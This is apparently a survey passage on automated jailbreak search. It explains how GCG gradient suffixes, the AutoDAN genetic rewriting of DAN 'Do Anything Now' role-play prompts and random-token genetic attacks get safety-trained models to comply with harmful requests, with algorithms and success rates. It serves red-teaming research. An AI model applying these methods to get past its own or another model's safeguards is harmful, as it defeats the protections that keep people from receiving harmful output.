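# Evolutionary and quality-diversity search for jailbreaks of safety-trained language models

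## What automated red teaming looks for, and how evolutionary search works

Large language models first learn from very large collections of text, and after this stage a model will continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They usually collect judgements on which of two answers is better, then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe the result as a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

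A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It may also have to get past other safeguards, such as the developer's system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the filters that many products run on the input, the output or both.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the gaps in safety training to two failure modes. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because a model acquires its general abilities from a much wider range of text than it learns refusals from, so it can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this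 second idea with the hypothesis that techniques that fail against a model individually may succeed in combination. If that is right, nobody can list the successful jailbreaks in advance, and developers have to search for them.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The practice goes back to US military simulations of the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024).

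### From human testers to model-written tests

The first large red-teaming efforts on language models relied on people. At the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Citing the same project, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that crowdsourced contributors tend to fall back on templates, so new prompts add little variety. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes manual red teaming as expensive and too slow for modern deployment cycles, and Mazeika and colleagues doubt that people could ever test the full range of unusual situations that a general-purpose model will meet.

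Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still rate human testers as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. In their public contest, more than 500 participants collectively defeated every challenge. The argument for automation rests mainly on price and scale, so it holds even if humans are the better attackers.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) showed early on what automated red teaming could do and how it could go wrong. One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. Given a one-line instruction, the first model wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The chatbot relied on a hand-written prompt rather than safety training to behave well,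 so these failures were not strictly jailbreaks, but later work kept the same setup.

The team then tried to raise that rate with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it produces high-reward outputs more often. Here, the question writer was rewarded when the chatbot gave an offensive reply. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the question writer kept producing variations of one question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

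Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and had penalized the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The "invisible" result came from the weakest penalty they tested. Under the strongest, the questions elicited fewer offensive replies but were about as difficult and as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. The automated questions also exposed different problems. Of the 100 noun phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human dataset. The method was therefore useful in 2022, provided that someone monitored the variety of the questions as well as the hit rate.

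### The shared loop

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the task as a search problem:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

Here *P* is the prompt, *G* is the harmful goal, LLM is the target (the model under attack), and $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of all possible sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. The judge is a model, a classifier or a rule that decides whether the reply counts as a success. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, that the judge should compare the reply with the original request, never with the rewritten prompt, because the rewriting may have disguised what the attacker wanted.

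A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10<sup>94</sup> different prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to try them all. A search needs to know which failed attempts came closer to success, and a yes-or-no verdict can't show this. Many methods therefore use a graded score, which lets the search build on near misses. In *JailbreakSkill* (2026), for instance, the judge gives each attempt a number, and the attempt succeeds if that number reaches a fixed threshold.

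Nasr and colleagues argue that most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, runs them against the target and scores the results, selects the most promising prompts, and uses them to update the method for proposing new ones. A program that swaps tokens and a person typing into a chat window both follow this cycle, but they carry out the steps differently.

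| Kind of attack | Who or what proposes | Typical score | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | A calculation on the target's weights that suggests token swaps | The probability that the target gives to an unsafe reply | The current string of tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model (a language model that writes attack prompts) | A reward computed from the target's behaviour | The attacker model's weights |
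| Genetic and other search | Random edits, or an attacker model that rewrites earlier candidates | A judge or classifier, sometimes with a measure of fluency | The pool of stored candidates |
| Human | A person | The person's own reading, or an automatic check | The person's idea of what works |

The feedback can be a written criticism instead of a numerical score. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the target criticizes each failed attempt before its session closes. A separate attacker model uses the criticism and the history of earlier attempts to write the next candidate, and the test environment resets. Unlike a score, which can only rank candidates, a criticism may also explain why one failed.

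The goals usually come from a public list, and three lists recur in this literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, of which 400 use only text and 110 involve an image. It reserves 410 of the 510 for final testing so that nobody tunes an attack on them. JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, matches 100 misuse behaviours with 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which show whether a model refuses too readily.

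These lists overlap. About 45% of the misuse behaviours in JailbreakBench come from AdvBench, HarmBench or a related competition, so a good result on two of them is weaker confirmation than a good result on two unrelated lists. *AJAR* (2026) adds that HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardize the goals and the labels but not the attack loop. The usual summary figure, the attack success rate (ASR), isn't standardized either. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of test cases that succeed, while *JailbreakSkill* counts a request as broken once any one of its attempts succeeds. Judges also disagree about the same replies. An ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a success and what total it was divided by.

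### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can score a candidate depends on access to the target, which comes at three levels.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, internal states and gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change an outcome, so the attacker can use it to find edits that are likely to help. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

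At the middle level, the attacker sends prompts and gets back replies along with the probabilities that the target assigned to possible tokens. The attacker can use these probabilities to detect small improvements that would probably go unnoticed in the replies alone. For example, if a change of wording lowers the probability of a refusal from 99% to 90%, the target will still refuse nearly every time, but the attacker can see that the change helped.

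At the third level, the attacker sees only the model's replies, as in an ordinary chat window. Papers use different terms for these levels, which affects how their results tables should be read. Nasr and colleagues count the middle level as a form of black-box access. *REPRO* (2026) uses a narrower and clearer definition, labeling the middle level gray-box and keeping "black-box" for access to text outputs alone.

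Xu and colleagues survey mostly attacks that use only the target model's replies, and they regard these as the broad practical threat because an attacker needs only a public interface. An attacker without white-box access can also develop prompts on a different model whose weights are public, then try them on the target. Success on a model other than the one used in the search is called transfer.

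Access also determines which algorithms can be used. Gradient methods need the slope of the score, while genetic algorithms and random search need only its value at the points they try, so they work at all three levels of access.

### A genetic algorithm at work on a harmless sentence

A genetic algorithm borrows its outline from natural selection. Suppose the goal is a sentence that mentions an animal, a colour, a place and some kind of weather. Fitness, the score by which the algorithm ranks its candidates, is one point for each item present, so the maximum is four. The search begins with a population, here four unpromising sentences:

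- "The brown dog slept very well." (animal and colour, 2 points)
- "My sister sang in the rain." (weather, 1 point)
- "A train stopped near the harbour." (place, 1 point)
- "We ate our soup too quickly." (0 points)

Selection first removes the soup sentence. The others become parents, and the dog sentence is used most often because it is the fittest. Crossover then combines two parents into a new candidate. Joining the subject of the first sentence to the predicate of the second gives "The brown dog sang in the rain", which scores 3, higher than either parent. Mutation alters a single parent. Adding one word to the new sentence gives "The brown dog sang in the harbour rain", which is slightly odd but has a perfect score. Most mutations give worse results. Replacing "brown" with "old", for example, lowers the score by a point, and selection will probably remove the result in the next round.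 The better new candidates replace the weakest members, and the cycle repeats until a candidate reaches the goal or the budget runs out.

"A white heron crossed the snowy field" would also score 4, but this run is unlikely ever to find it. The dog sentence led early, so it produced most of the offspring, and within a few generations all four places in the population may hold near-copies of it. Crossover between near-copies produces more near-copies. A series of one-word changes could in principle turn the dog sentence into the heron sentence, but both score the same, and the fitness rule doesn't reward a candidate for differing from the rest of the population. On harder problems, reaching a different solution often requires passing through worse candidates, which selection removes.

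A search that rewards only the best score therefore tends to converge on one solution and its close relatives. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, not a genetic algorithm, but their "invisible" questions arose from the same kind of pressure. This hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one working prompt, but a developer who wants to repair the model is left with a thousand examples of one weakness and no information about the others. Quality-diversity search addresses this problem by keeping the best candidate of each of many different kinds. The problem persisted in 2026, when Xu and colleagues found that most jailbreak methods relied on human-designed strategies and reused a few fixed patterns.

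### Measuring gibberish

To turn this into a search for jailbreaks, one replaces the sentences with prompts and the four-point rule with a judge's score. Mutation then becomes a difficulty, because a random change to an English sentence usually damages it. Nasr and colleagues get round this by having a language model suggest the mutations. Other methods let the text degenerate into strings that no person would write, and researchers measure how far it has degenerated by its perplexity, a number that expresses how improbable a language model finds a text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula for a text *W* of *n* tokens:

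$$\text{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

The term $\Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, negates the result and exponentiates it, which gives one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If that mean is 1/50, the perplexity is 50, the same as if the model had assigned equal probability to 50 tokens at every step. Because the mean is geometric, a single very unlikely token can raise the perplexity sharply. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/250 give a perplexity of 50, whereas using their arithmetic mean, about 1/19, would give only 19.

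Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and is a poor guide to whether an edit has changed the meaning or whether a human reader would object. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 136.60. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1044.97, while changing that word to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237.38.

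A defender can use perplexity as a filter by rejecting every prompt above some threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that such a filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, on average across their models. Some false positives are inherent to the method because computer code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. An attacker can also make low perplexity part of the fitness score. Attackers often calculate perplexity with the target model and defenders with some other strong model, and a threshold chosen for one model does not carry over to another.

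## GCG: building a jailbreak suffix from gradients

Researchers who propose a new jailbreak search usually compare it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the white-box attack that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced in 2023. GCG appends a string of about 20 tokens to the harmful request, then changes that string one token at a time until the model complies. The finished suffix is usually gibberish.

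### The objective and the cycle

GCG takes its score from the first few words of the reply. The attacker writes down an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, then searches for a suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

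Here $x_{1:n}$ is the model's input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the desired opening of *H* tokens. Suppose the opening has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half. The whole opening then has a probability of 1/256 and a loss of about 5.5. A suffix that raises each probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.8.

Zou and colleagues rejected two other objectives. Targeting a complete harmful answer would require one wording when many would do, and would tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only an agreeable first word would be too weak, because a suffix could produce that word by making the model drop the request and do something harmless instead. Their choice rests on the expectation that a model will continue once it has begun to comply, but this doesn't always happen. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva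 and Sharif, 2025) reports GCG prompts that produced an agreeable opening followed by a refusal.

Each step of the search runs as follows, with the settings of the original paper:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position of the suffix, and shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
2. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists.
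3. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and calculate the true loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

A suffix with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a million possible single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then tests a tenth of them on the model. Viewed as a genetic algorithm, GCG has a population of one, no crossover, and mutations guided by the gradient. The published pseudocode doesn't compare the best candidate with the suffix it replaces, so a step can make the suffix worse.

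Most of these parts came from AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. On the task of making a model reproduce an exact harmful string, this change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B, a lightly safeguarded open model, and from 3% to 57% on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A full run takes 500 steps, so one suffix requires 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations, plus 500 gradient calculations. Each evaluation only scores the fixed opening and doesn't generate a reply. A suffix meant to work on 25 requests could need 25 times as many evaluations, or 6.4 million, although the paper's procedure adds the requests gradually and so needs fewer. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, timed GCG against three other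 white-box attacks on the same graphics card and found that it was by far the slowest. In a transfer attack, the attacker does all this work on their own copy of a model, and the target receives only a handful of queries.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The gradient is reliable only for very small changes, and a token can't change by a small amount. GCG gets round this by treating each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model converts the list into an embedding, the set of numbers that represents the token internally, and from there on the calculation is smooth. *TAO-Attack* (2026) writes the score for placing token *v* at position *i* as

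$$g_{vi} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

where $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the embedding of the new token and $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient at the current one. A more negative score predicts a larger drop in the loss. The prediction assumes that the loss keeps changing at its present rate all the way to the new token, which may lie far from the old one.

*TAO-Attack* also faults the score for mixing the direction of a step with its length. Suppose one swap moves the embedding 10 units at an angle whose cosine with the downhill direction is 0.3, and another moves it 2 units with a cosine of 0.9. The predicted gains are proportional to 3 and 1.8, so GCG ranks the first swap higher, even though it is badly aimed and its length makes the straight-line estimate less reliable.

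*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for texts that activate chosen features inside a model, tested how well the gradient ranking predicts real improvements. Among the swaps that helped in GCG runs, high and low ranks were about equally common. When tokens were sampled uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those ranked favourably. The gradient thus seems good enough to discard most of the vocabulary, but it is little help in choosing the best token from the shortlist. It also undervalued certain tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

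GCG tolerates such errors because it uses the true loss to make the final choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the gradient with a prediction from the model's internal states. The prediction takes less compute and need not be exact. A separate weakness is GCG's greedy choice, which can leave the search stuck on a poor suffix, according to *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). That paper addresses the problem by picking tokens with some randomness.

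Another option is to make the problem continuous. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes Soft-GCG, which keeps an adjustable weight for every token at every position and feeds the model a blend of embeddings. The attacker must eventually turn the blend back into real tokens, which is difficult. Two earlier continuous methods reproduced none of the exact strings in the 2023 tests. By 2025 the approach had become competitive. Biswas and colleagues reported a higher overall ASR than GCG on all five open models they attacked. On Mistral-7B, for example, their method succeeded on 60.0% of 200 requests, compared with 49.5% for GCG.

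### What the original paper claimed

The 2023 paper made two claims beyond breaking one model on one request. The first was universality, meaning that a single suffix works on many requests. The team summed the losses over 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, the suffix succeeded on 98% for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

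The second claim was that the suffixes transfer to other models. The team optimized suffixes on Vicuna models, and in one run also on Guanaco, another open family, then tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Target, all from 2023 or earlier | Request alone | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes |
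|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The highest success rates allow the attacker four tries per request, and for PaLM-2 Zou and colleagues also checked eight sampled replies per try. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models than its table does. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate on GPT-3.5 may be partly due to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations. They also found that transfer improved during roughly the first half of a run and then declined while the loss kept falling, apparently because the later steps fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the source models.

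Even the white-box results vary between teams. The original paper reported a 56% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat for suffixes each built for one AdvBench request. A 2026 test got 40% on the same model, and Biswas and colleagues got 6 successes in 50 (12%). The teams used different judges, and Biswas and colleagues required two automatic judges to agree.

### Why some suffixes work so widely

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied this question on an unusually large scale. They used four open models, the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 100 GCG suffixes per request. They tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it wasn't built for, which gave 990,000 observations per model. They describe their results as transfer, but most of their evidence concerns new requests on the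 same model, which the 2023 paper calls universality.

Their explanation uses the refusal direction, an idea from earlier research. A model's internal state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, its activations. Averaging the activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones gives a direction **v**. Adding **v** to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. The team then measured how far a suffix moves a request back along this direction:

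$$\text{suffix push} = \langle \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_{\text{request + suffix}}, \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

Suffix push predicted success on every model. When it was analyzed alone, a one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of a jailbreak by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. A shift at right angles to **v** also predicted success when analyzed alone, but in the joint analysis its effect was smaller, and it was positive on some models and negative on others. Requests that started further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation.

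A strong push away from refusal nearly describes a successful jailbreak, so the correlation alone explains less than its size suggests. To test for a causal effect, the team added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The ASR over 40,000 pairs of request and suffix rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six reward strengths, but fell to about 1% at the two strongest. A reward for the sideways shift raised the ASR from 1.5% to 2.7% on a smaller sample. Rewording requests to lie less along the refusal direction also helped, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). The refusal direction seems to affect whether a jailbreak succeeds, although using it to guide the search makes GCG only a little stronger.

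There is less evidence on transfer between models, with 9,900 observations in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. Suffix push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to show any pattern.

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how a suffix produces such a shift. They built 1,200 suffixes on Google's small Gemma 2 model, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20 to 60%. When the team blocked the suffix from influencing the few fixed tokens that the chat format places between the user's message and the reply, nearly every jailbreak failed. Most still failed when the team also started the reply with an agreeable opening, so the suffix does more than produce the words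 that GCG optimizes for.

In successful attacks, the suffix supplied most of the information that reached these last tokens, and the harmful request supplied almost none. This fits the findings on the refusal direction, since a model is less likely to refuse a request that barely affects these tokens. The more a suffix dominated, the more requests it tended to work on, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Rewarding dominance during the search raised the average share of requests that a suffix jailbreaks from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1. Damping the strongest 1% of these influences cut GCG's success from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and lowered general benchmark scores by about two percentage points or less. This test reused suffixes from searches on undefended models, so an attack adapted to the defense might do better.

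### Moving the string to the front

GCG can also optimize tokens placed before the request instead of after it. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested this on five open models with 100 AdvBench requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. The prefix attack succeeded more often than the suffix attack on Qwen 2.5 (60% against 45%) and less often on Mistral (71% against 94%). On the other three models, the suffix attack led by one to eight percentage points.

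They also moved finished strings to the opposite end of the prompt and counted a success if either position worked. This made little difference in most of the white-box tests but a large difference in some transfers to other models. Suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on Vicuna for 24% of requests in their original position and 73% when either position counted. The higher rate comes from two attempts per request instead of one, and Vicuna is easy to jailbreak. Moving the strings hardly helped against Llama 2, where transfer from the other four models stayed at 0 or 1%.

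Prefixes may also work by a mechanism other than dominance. When a prefix jailbroke Llama 2, most layers still attended more to the harmful request than to the optimized tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues used a simpler measure of attention than Ben-Tov and colleagues did, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

### Readable text from gradients

GCG produces gibberish because its loss doesn't reward readable text. Penalizing high perplexity when choosing among the tested swaps only partly fixes this. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the penalty on Vicuna-7B with suffixes trained on 25 requests, and average perplexity fell from 287,884 to 1,143, compared with a median of 126 for real user prompts. The penalty comes too late, because the gradient has often already removed every readable token from the shortlist. Editing a fixed-length string is also difficult,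 since changing an early word can disrupt everything after it.

Their own method writes the text from left to right, as a language model does. For each new position, it shortlists tokens by adding the gradient score to the log-probability that the model gives each token as a continuation. It then calculates an exact score for every shortlisted token *x*:

$$w \log p(\text{opening} \mid \text{request}, \text{text so far}, x) + \log p(x \mid \text{request}, \text{text so far})$$

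The first term is GCG's objective with a weight *w*, and the second rewards readability. Their relative influence depends on how predictable the next word is. After "once upon a", only one word is likely, so the second term determines the choice. Where many words would fit, their log-probabilities are similar, so the first term can determine which is chosen. The method samples a token according to these scores, repeats the process until the best candidate stops changing, then fixes the token and moves on to the next.

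The search relied on gradients but still produced readable suffixes, with an average perplexity of 12 on Vicuna-7B, well below that of ordinary prompts. They succeeded on 88% of new requests, compared with 96% for plain GCG, where success meant any reply without a standard refusal phrase. Some placed the request in a fictional setting or asked for an answer in another language, as human attackers do, although the search was given no examples of these tricks.

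Two different methods from the same year are called AutoDAN. The one by Zhu and colleagues is a gradient method and the one by Liu, Xu and colleagues is a genetic algorithm, so a results table that lists only "AutoDAN" could be referring to either.

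## AutoDAN: a genetic algorithm that rewrites jailbreak prompts

The genetic AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote. In late 2022, chatbot users began sharing prompts called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which ask the model to play a character without restrictions. DAN prompts are readable, but someone has to write each one, and they often stop working when a developer updates the model. GCG needs no human author but produces gibberish. In *AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to get readable text without the manual work by using a genetic algorithm to revise a DAN prompt.

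### One generation of the search

AutoDAN runs a new search for every harmful request. GPT-4 writes the starting population by repeatedly revising the handwritten jailbreak without changing its length. The revisions differ in vocabulary and sentence structure but keep the original's line of argument, which random edits would soon destroy.

Each prompt then receives a fitness score, which is the log-probability that the target gives to an agreeable opening. This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. The top 10% of prompts pass unchanged into the next generation, a rule called elitism, so the best score never falls. The algorithm fills the other places with offspring, and it draws the parents at random with better odds for fitter prompts:

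$$P(J_i) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the fitness of prompt $J_i$, and the sum runs over the competing prompts. Suppose three prompts have fitness values of −1.0, −1.5 and −3.0. Their exponentials are 0.368, 0.223 and 0.050, which sum to 0.641, so their chances of selection are about 57%, 35% and 8%. Because fitness is a log-probability, each exponential is the probability of the agreeable opening, so a prompt that makes the opening twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent.

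The weakest of the three still has a real chance of being selected, which preserves some variety. This protection disappears when the scores are further apart. A prompt that scores 5 points below the leader has only 1/148 of the leader's chance.

Half the time, a parent then exchanges sentences with another parent. The algorithm cuts both texts between sentences at up to five places and decides at random which offspring gets which piece. Finally, each offspring has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 revises it again.

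Liu and colleagues call this simpler version AutoDAN-GA. Crossover only rearranges existing sentences, and new wording is rare, so in their plot the loss soon stops improving. Their full, hierarchical method, AutoDAN-HGA, also searches at the level of single words. It scores each word, except very common words and names, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it. It then averages this score with the word's score from the previous round, a step the team calls momentum, so that one unusual round doesn't change a score too much. The highest-scoring words replace near-synonyms in other prompts. Five rounds of word replacement come before each round of sentence exchange.

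Under this scoring, a word also gets credit for the other words in its prompt. In the four harmless sentences about animals and weather, "slept" would score 2 because it shares a sentence with "brown dog", and "rain" would score only 1, although "rain" meets one of the conditions and "slept" meets none. Averaging corrects such errors only when a word occurs in many different contexts, and paraphrases of a single text provide few.

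The search ends when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or after 100 iterations.

### No gradients, but not black-box

AutoDAN requires the middle level of access to the target model. Its fitness score uses the model's output probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show, but AutoDAN doesn't need gradients.

Later papers classify AutoDAN inconsistently. Xu and colleagues list it as white-box, while *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as black-box, a label that AutoDAN's fitness function rules out. Liu and colleagues ran their searches on open models and describe those tests as white-box. To attack a closed model, they evolved prompts on an open one and hoped the prompts would transfer.

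### Results on models from 2023

The main test used 520 AdvBench requests and three open models. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, without a system prompt, AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of the requests, GCG on 45.4%, and the handwritten jailbreak alone on 2.3%. On Vicuna and Guanaco, both automated attacks succeeded on more than 97% of the requests, so their success rates differed little.

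The size of AutoDAN's lead on Llama 2 depends on how well GCG performed. Liu and colleagues ran GCG for 1,000 steps, twice as many as in the original GCG paper, but got a lower success rate than the 56% reported there. Compared with the 56% rate, AutoDAN would lead by about five percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each reply answered the request. On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of five human raters 90% of the time, compared with 76% for the keyword test, which can count a full answer as a refusal if it comes with a warning that the activity is illegal. When GPT-4 judged the replies, AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Llama 2 widened to 65.6% against 43.1%, but GCG did better on Guanaco, with 97.5% against 93.7%. The simpler AutoDAN-GA also scored slightly higher than the hierarchical version on both Vicuna and Guanaco. The evidence that AutoDAN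 is stronger than GCG, and that searching over words helps, thus comes mainly from Llama 2.

A prompt evolved for one request often worked on others. When the team tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list, AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 28% on Llama 2, compared with 31% and 13% for GCG's suffixes. So on Llama 2, more than half of AutoDAN's success came from fitting the prompt to a particular request. AutoDAN's prompts also had far lower perplexity than GCG's suffixes and transferred better between the open models.

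### Evolution or the human seed?

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of AutoDAN mattered by adding them one at a time and measuring the keyword ASR on Llama 2.

| Version | ASR | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak without a search | 2.3% | – |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 27.3% | 838 |
| With the handwritten jailbreak as its start | 41.5% | 767 |
| With mutation by GPT-4 as well | 56.2% | 723 |
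| With the search over words as well | 60.8% | 715 |

GCG needed 922 seconds per request on the same hardware. AutoDAN became faster as it succeeded more often, because each search stops at its first success.

Starting from a handwritten prompt added 14 percentage points, and GPT-4's rewriting added 15. Word search added less than 5, even though it kept the loss falling long after the simpler version stalled. The handwritten prompt almost never worked on Llama 2 by itself, so it helped by giving the search a better region to explore.

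The plain genetic algorithm also had human help, because it started from an instruction of similar length that told the model to respond to every query. The table therefore has no run that started from random text. It also has no run in which GPT-4 paraphrases the handwritten jailbreak many times without any selection among the results. Repeated attempts can raise a success rate without evolution. If every attempt had an independent 2.3% chance, 40 attempts would succeed at least once about 61% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a request that fails with one paraphrase will probably fail with the next. Without the paraphrase-only run, we can't tell how much of the gain is due to selection and crossover.

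In a smaller test on 100 requests, AutoDAN-GA succeeded on 51% when GPT-4 wrote the starting population, but on only 33% when a program created it by replacing words with dictionary synonyms. GPT-4 later rewrites just one offspring in a hundred, so much of its contribution probably comes before the first round of selection. AutoDAN therefore relies on people for the basic idea and on a stronger language model for much of the variation.

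### Where AutoDAN struggles

The 60.8% success rate is for Llama 2 without its system prompt, which serves as a safeguard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic algorithm performs poorly when the model has a strong system prompt, but they give no success rate for this case. They compare the problem to vanishing gradients, which occur when a training signal becomes too weak to show which changes would help. Similarly, an evolutionary search needs some candidates to score noticeably better than others, so it has little basis for selection if the system prompt makes every paraphrase fail in much the same way.

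Stronger safety training can also make the method fail on most requests. In HarmBench's tests, which Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) reprint in *TurboFuzzLLM*, AutoDAN succeeded on 97.5% of 200 requests to Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, but Zephyr already complied with 83% of them without any disguise. On R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG, AutoDAN succeeded on 10.5% of requests, compared with 5.2% for a set of human-written jailbreaks and 1% for unaltered requests.

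### Starting from random tokens

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023), published a month before AutoDAN, describes a genetic attack that uses neither a handwritten jailbreak nor the model's output probabilities. Its population consists of random strings of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, and each string serves as a suffix for many requests. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks two suffixes at random and keeps the fitter one. Two parents then swap all tokens after a randomly chosen position, and mutation replaces random tokens with random new ones.

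The attacker sees only the model's replies, so fitness has to be computed from their text. A separate model converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the desired agreeable opening. Fitness is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, averaged over 50 requests that are newly selected each time. This gives partial credit to a reply that merely sounds more cooperative than a refusal.

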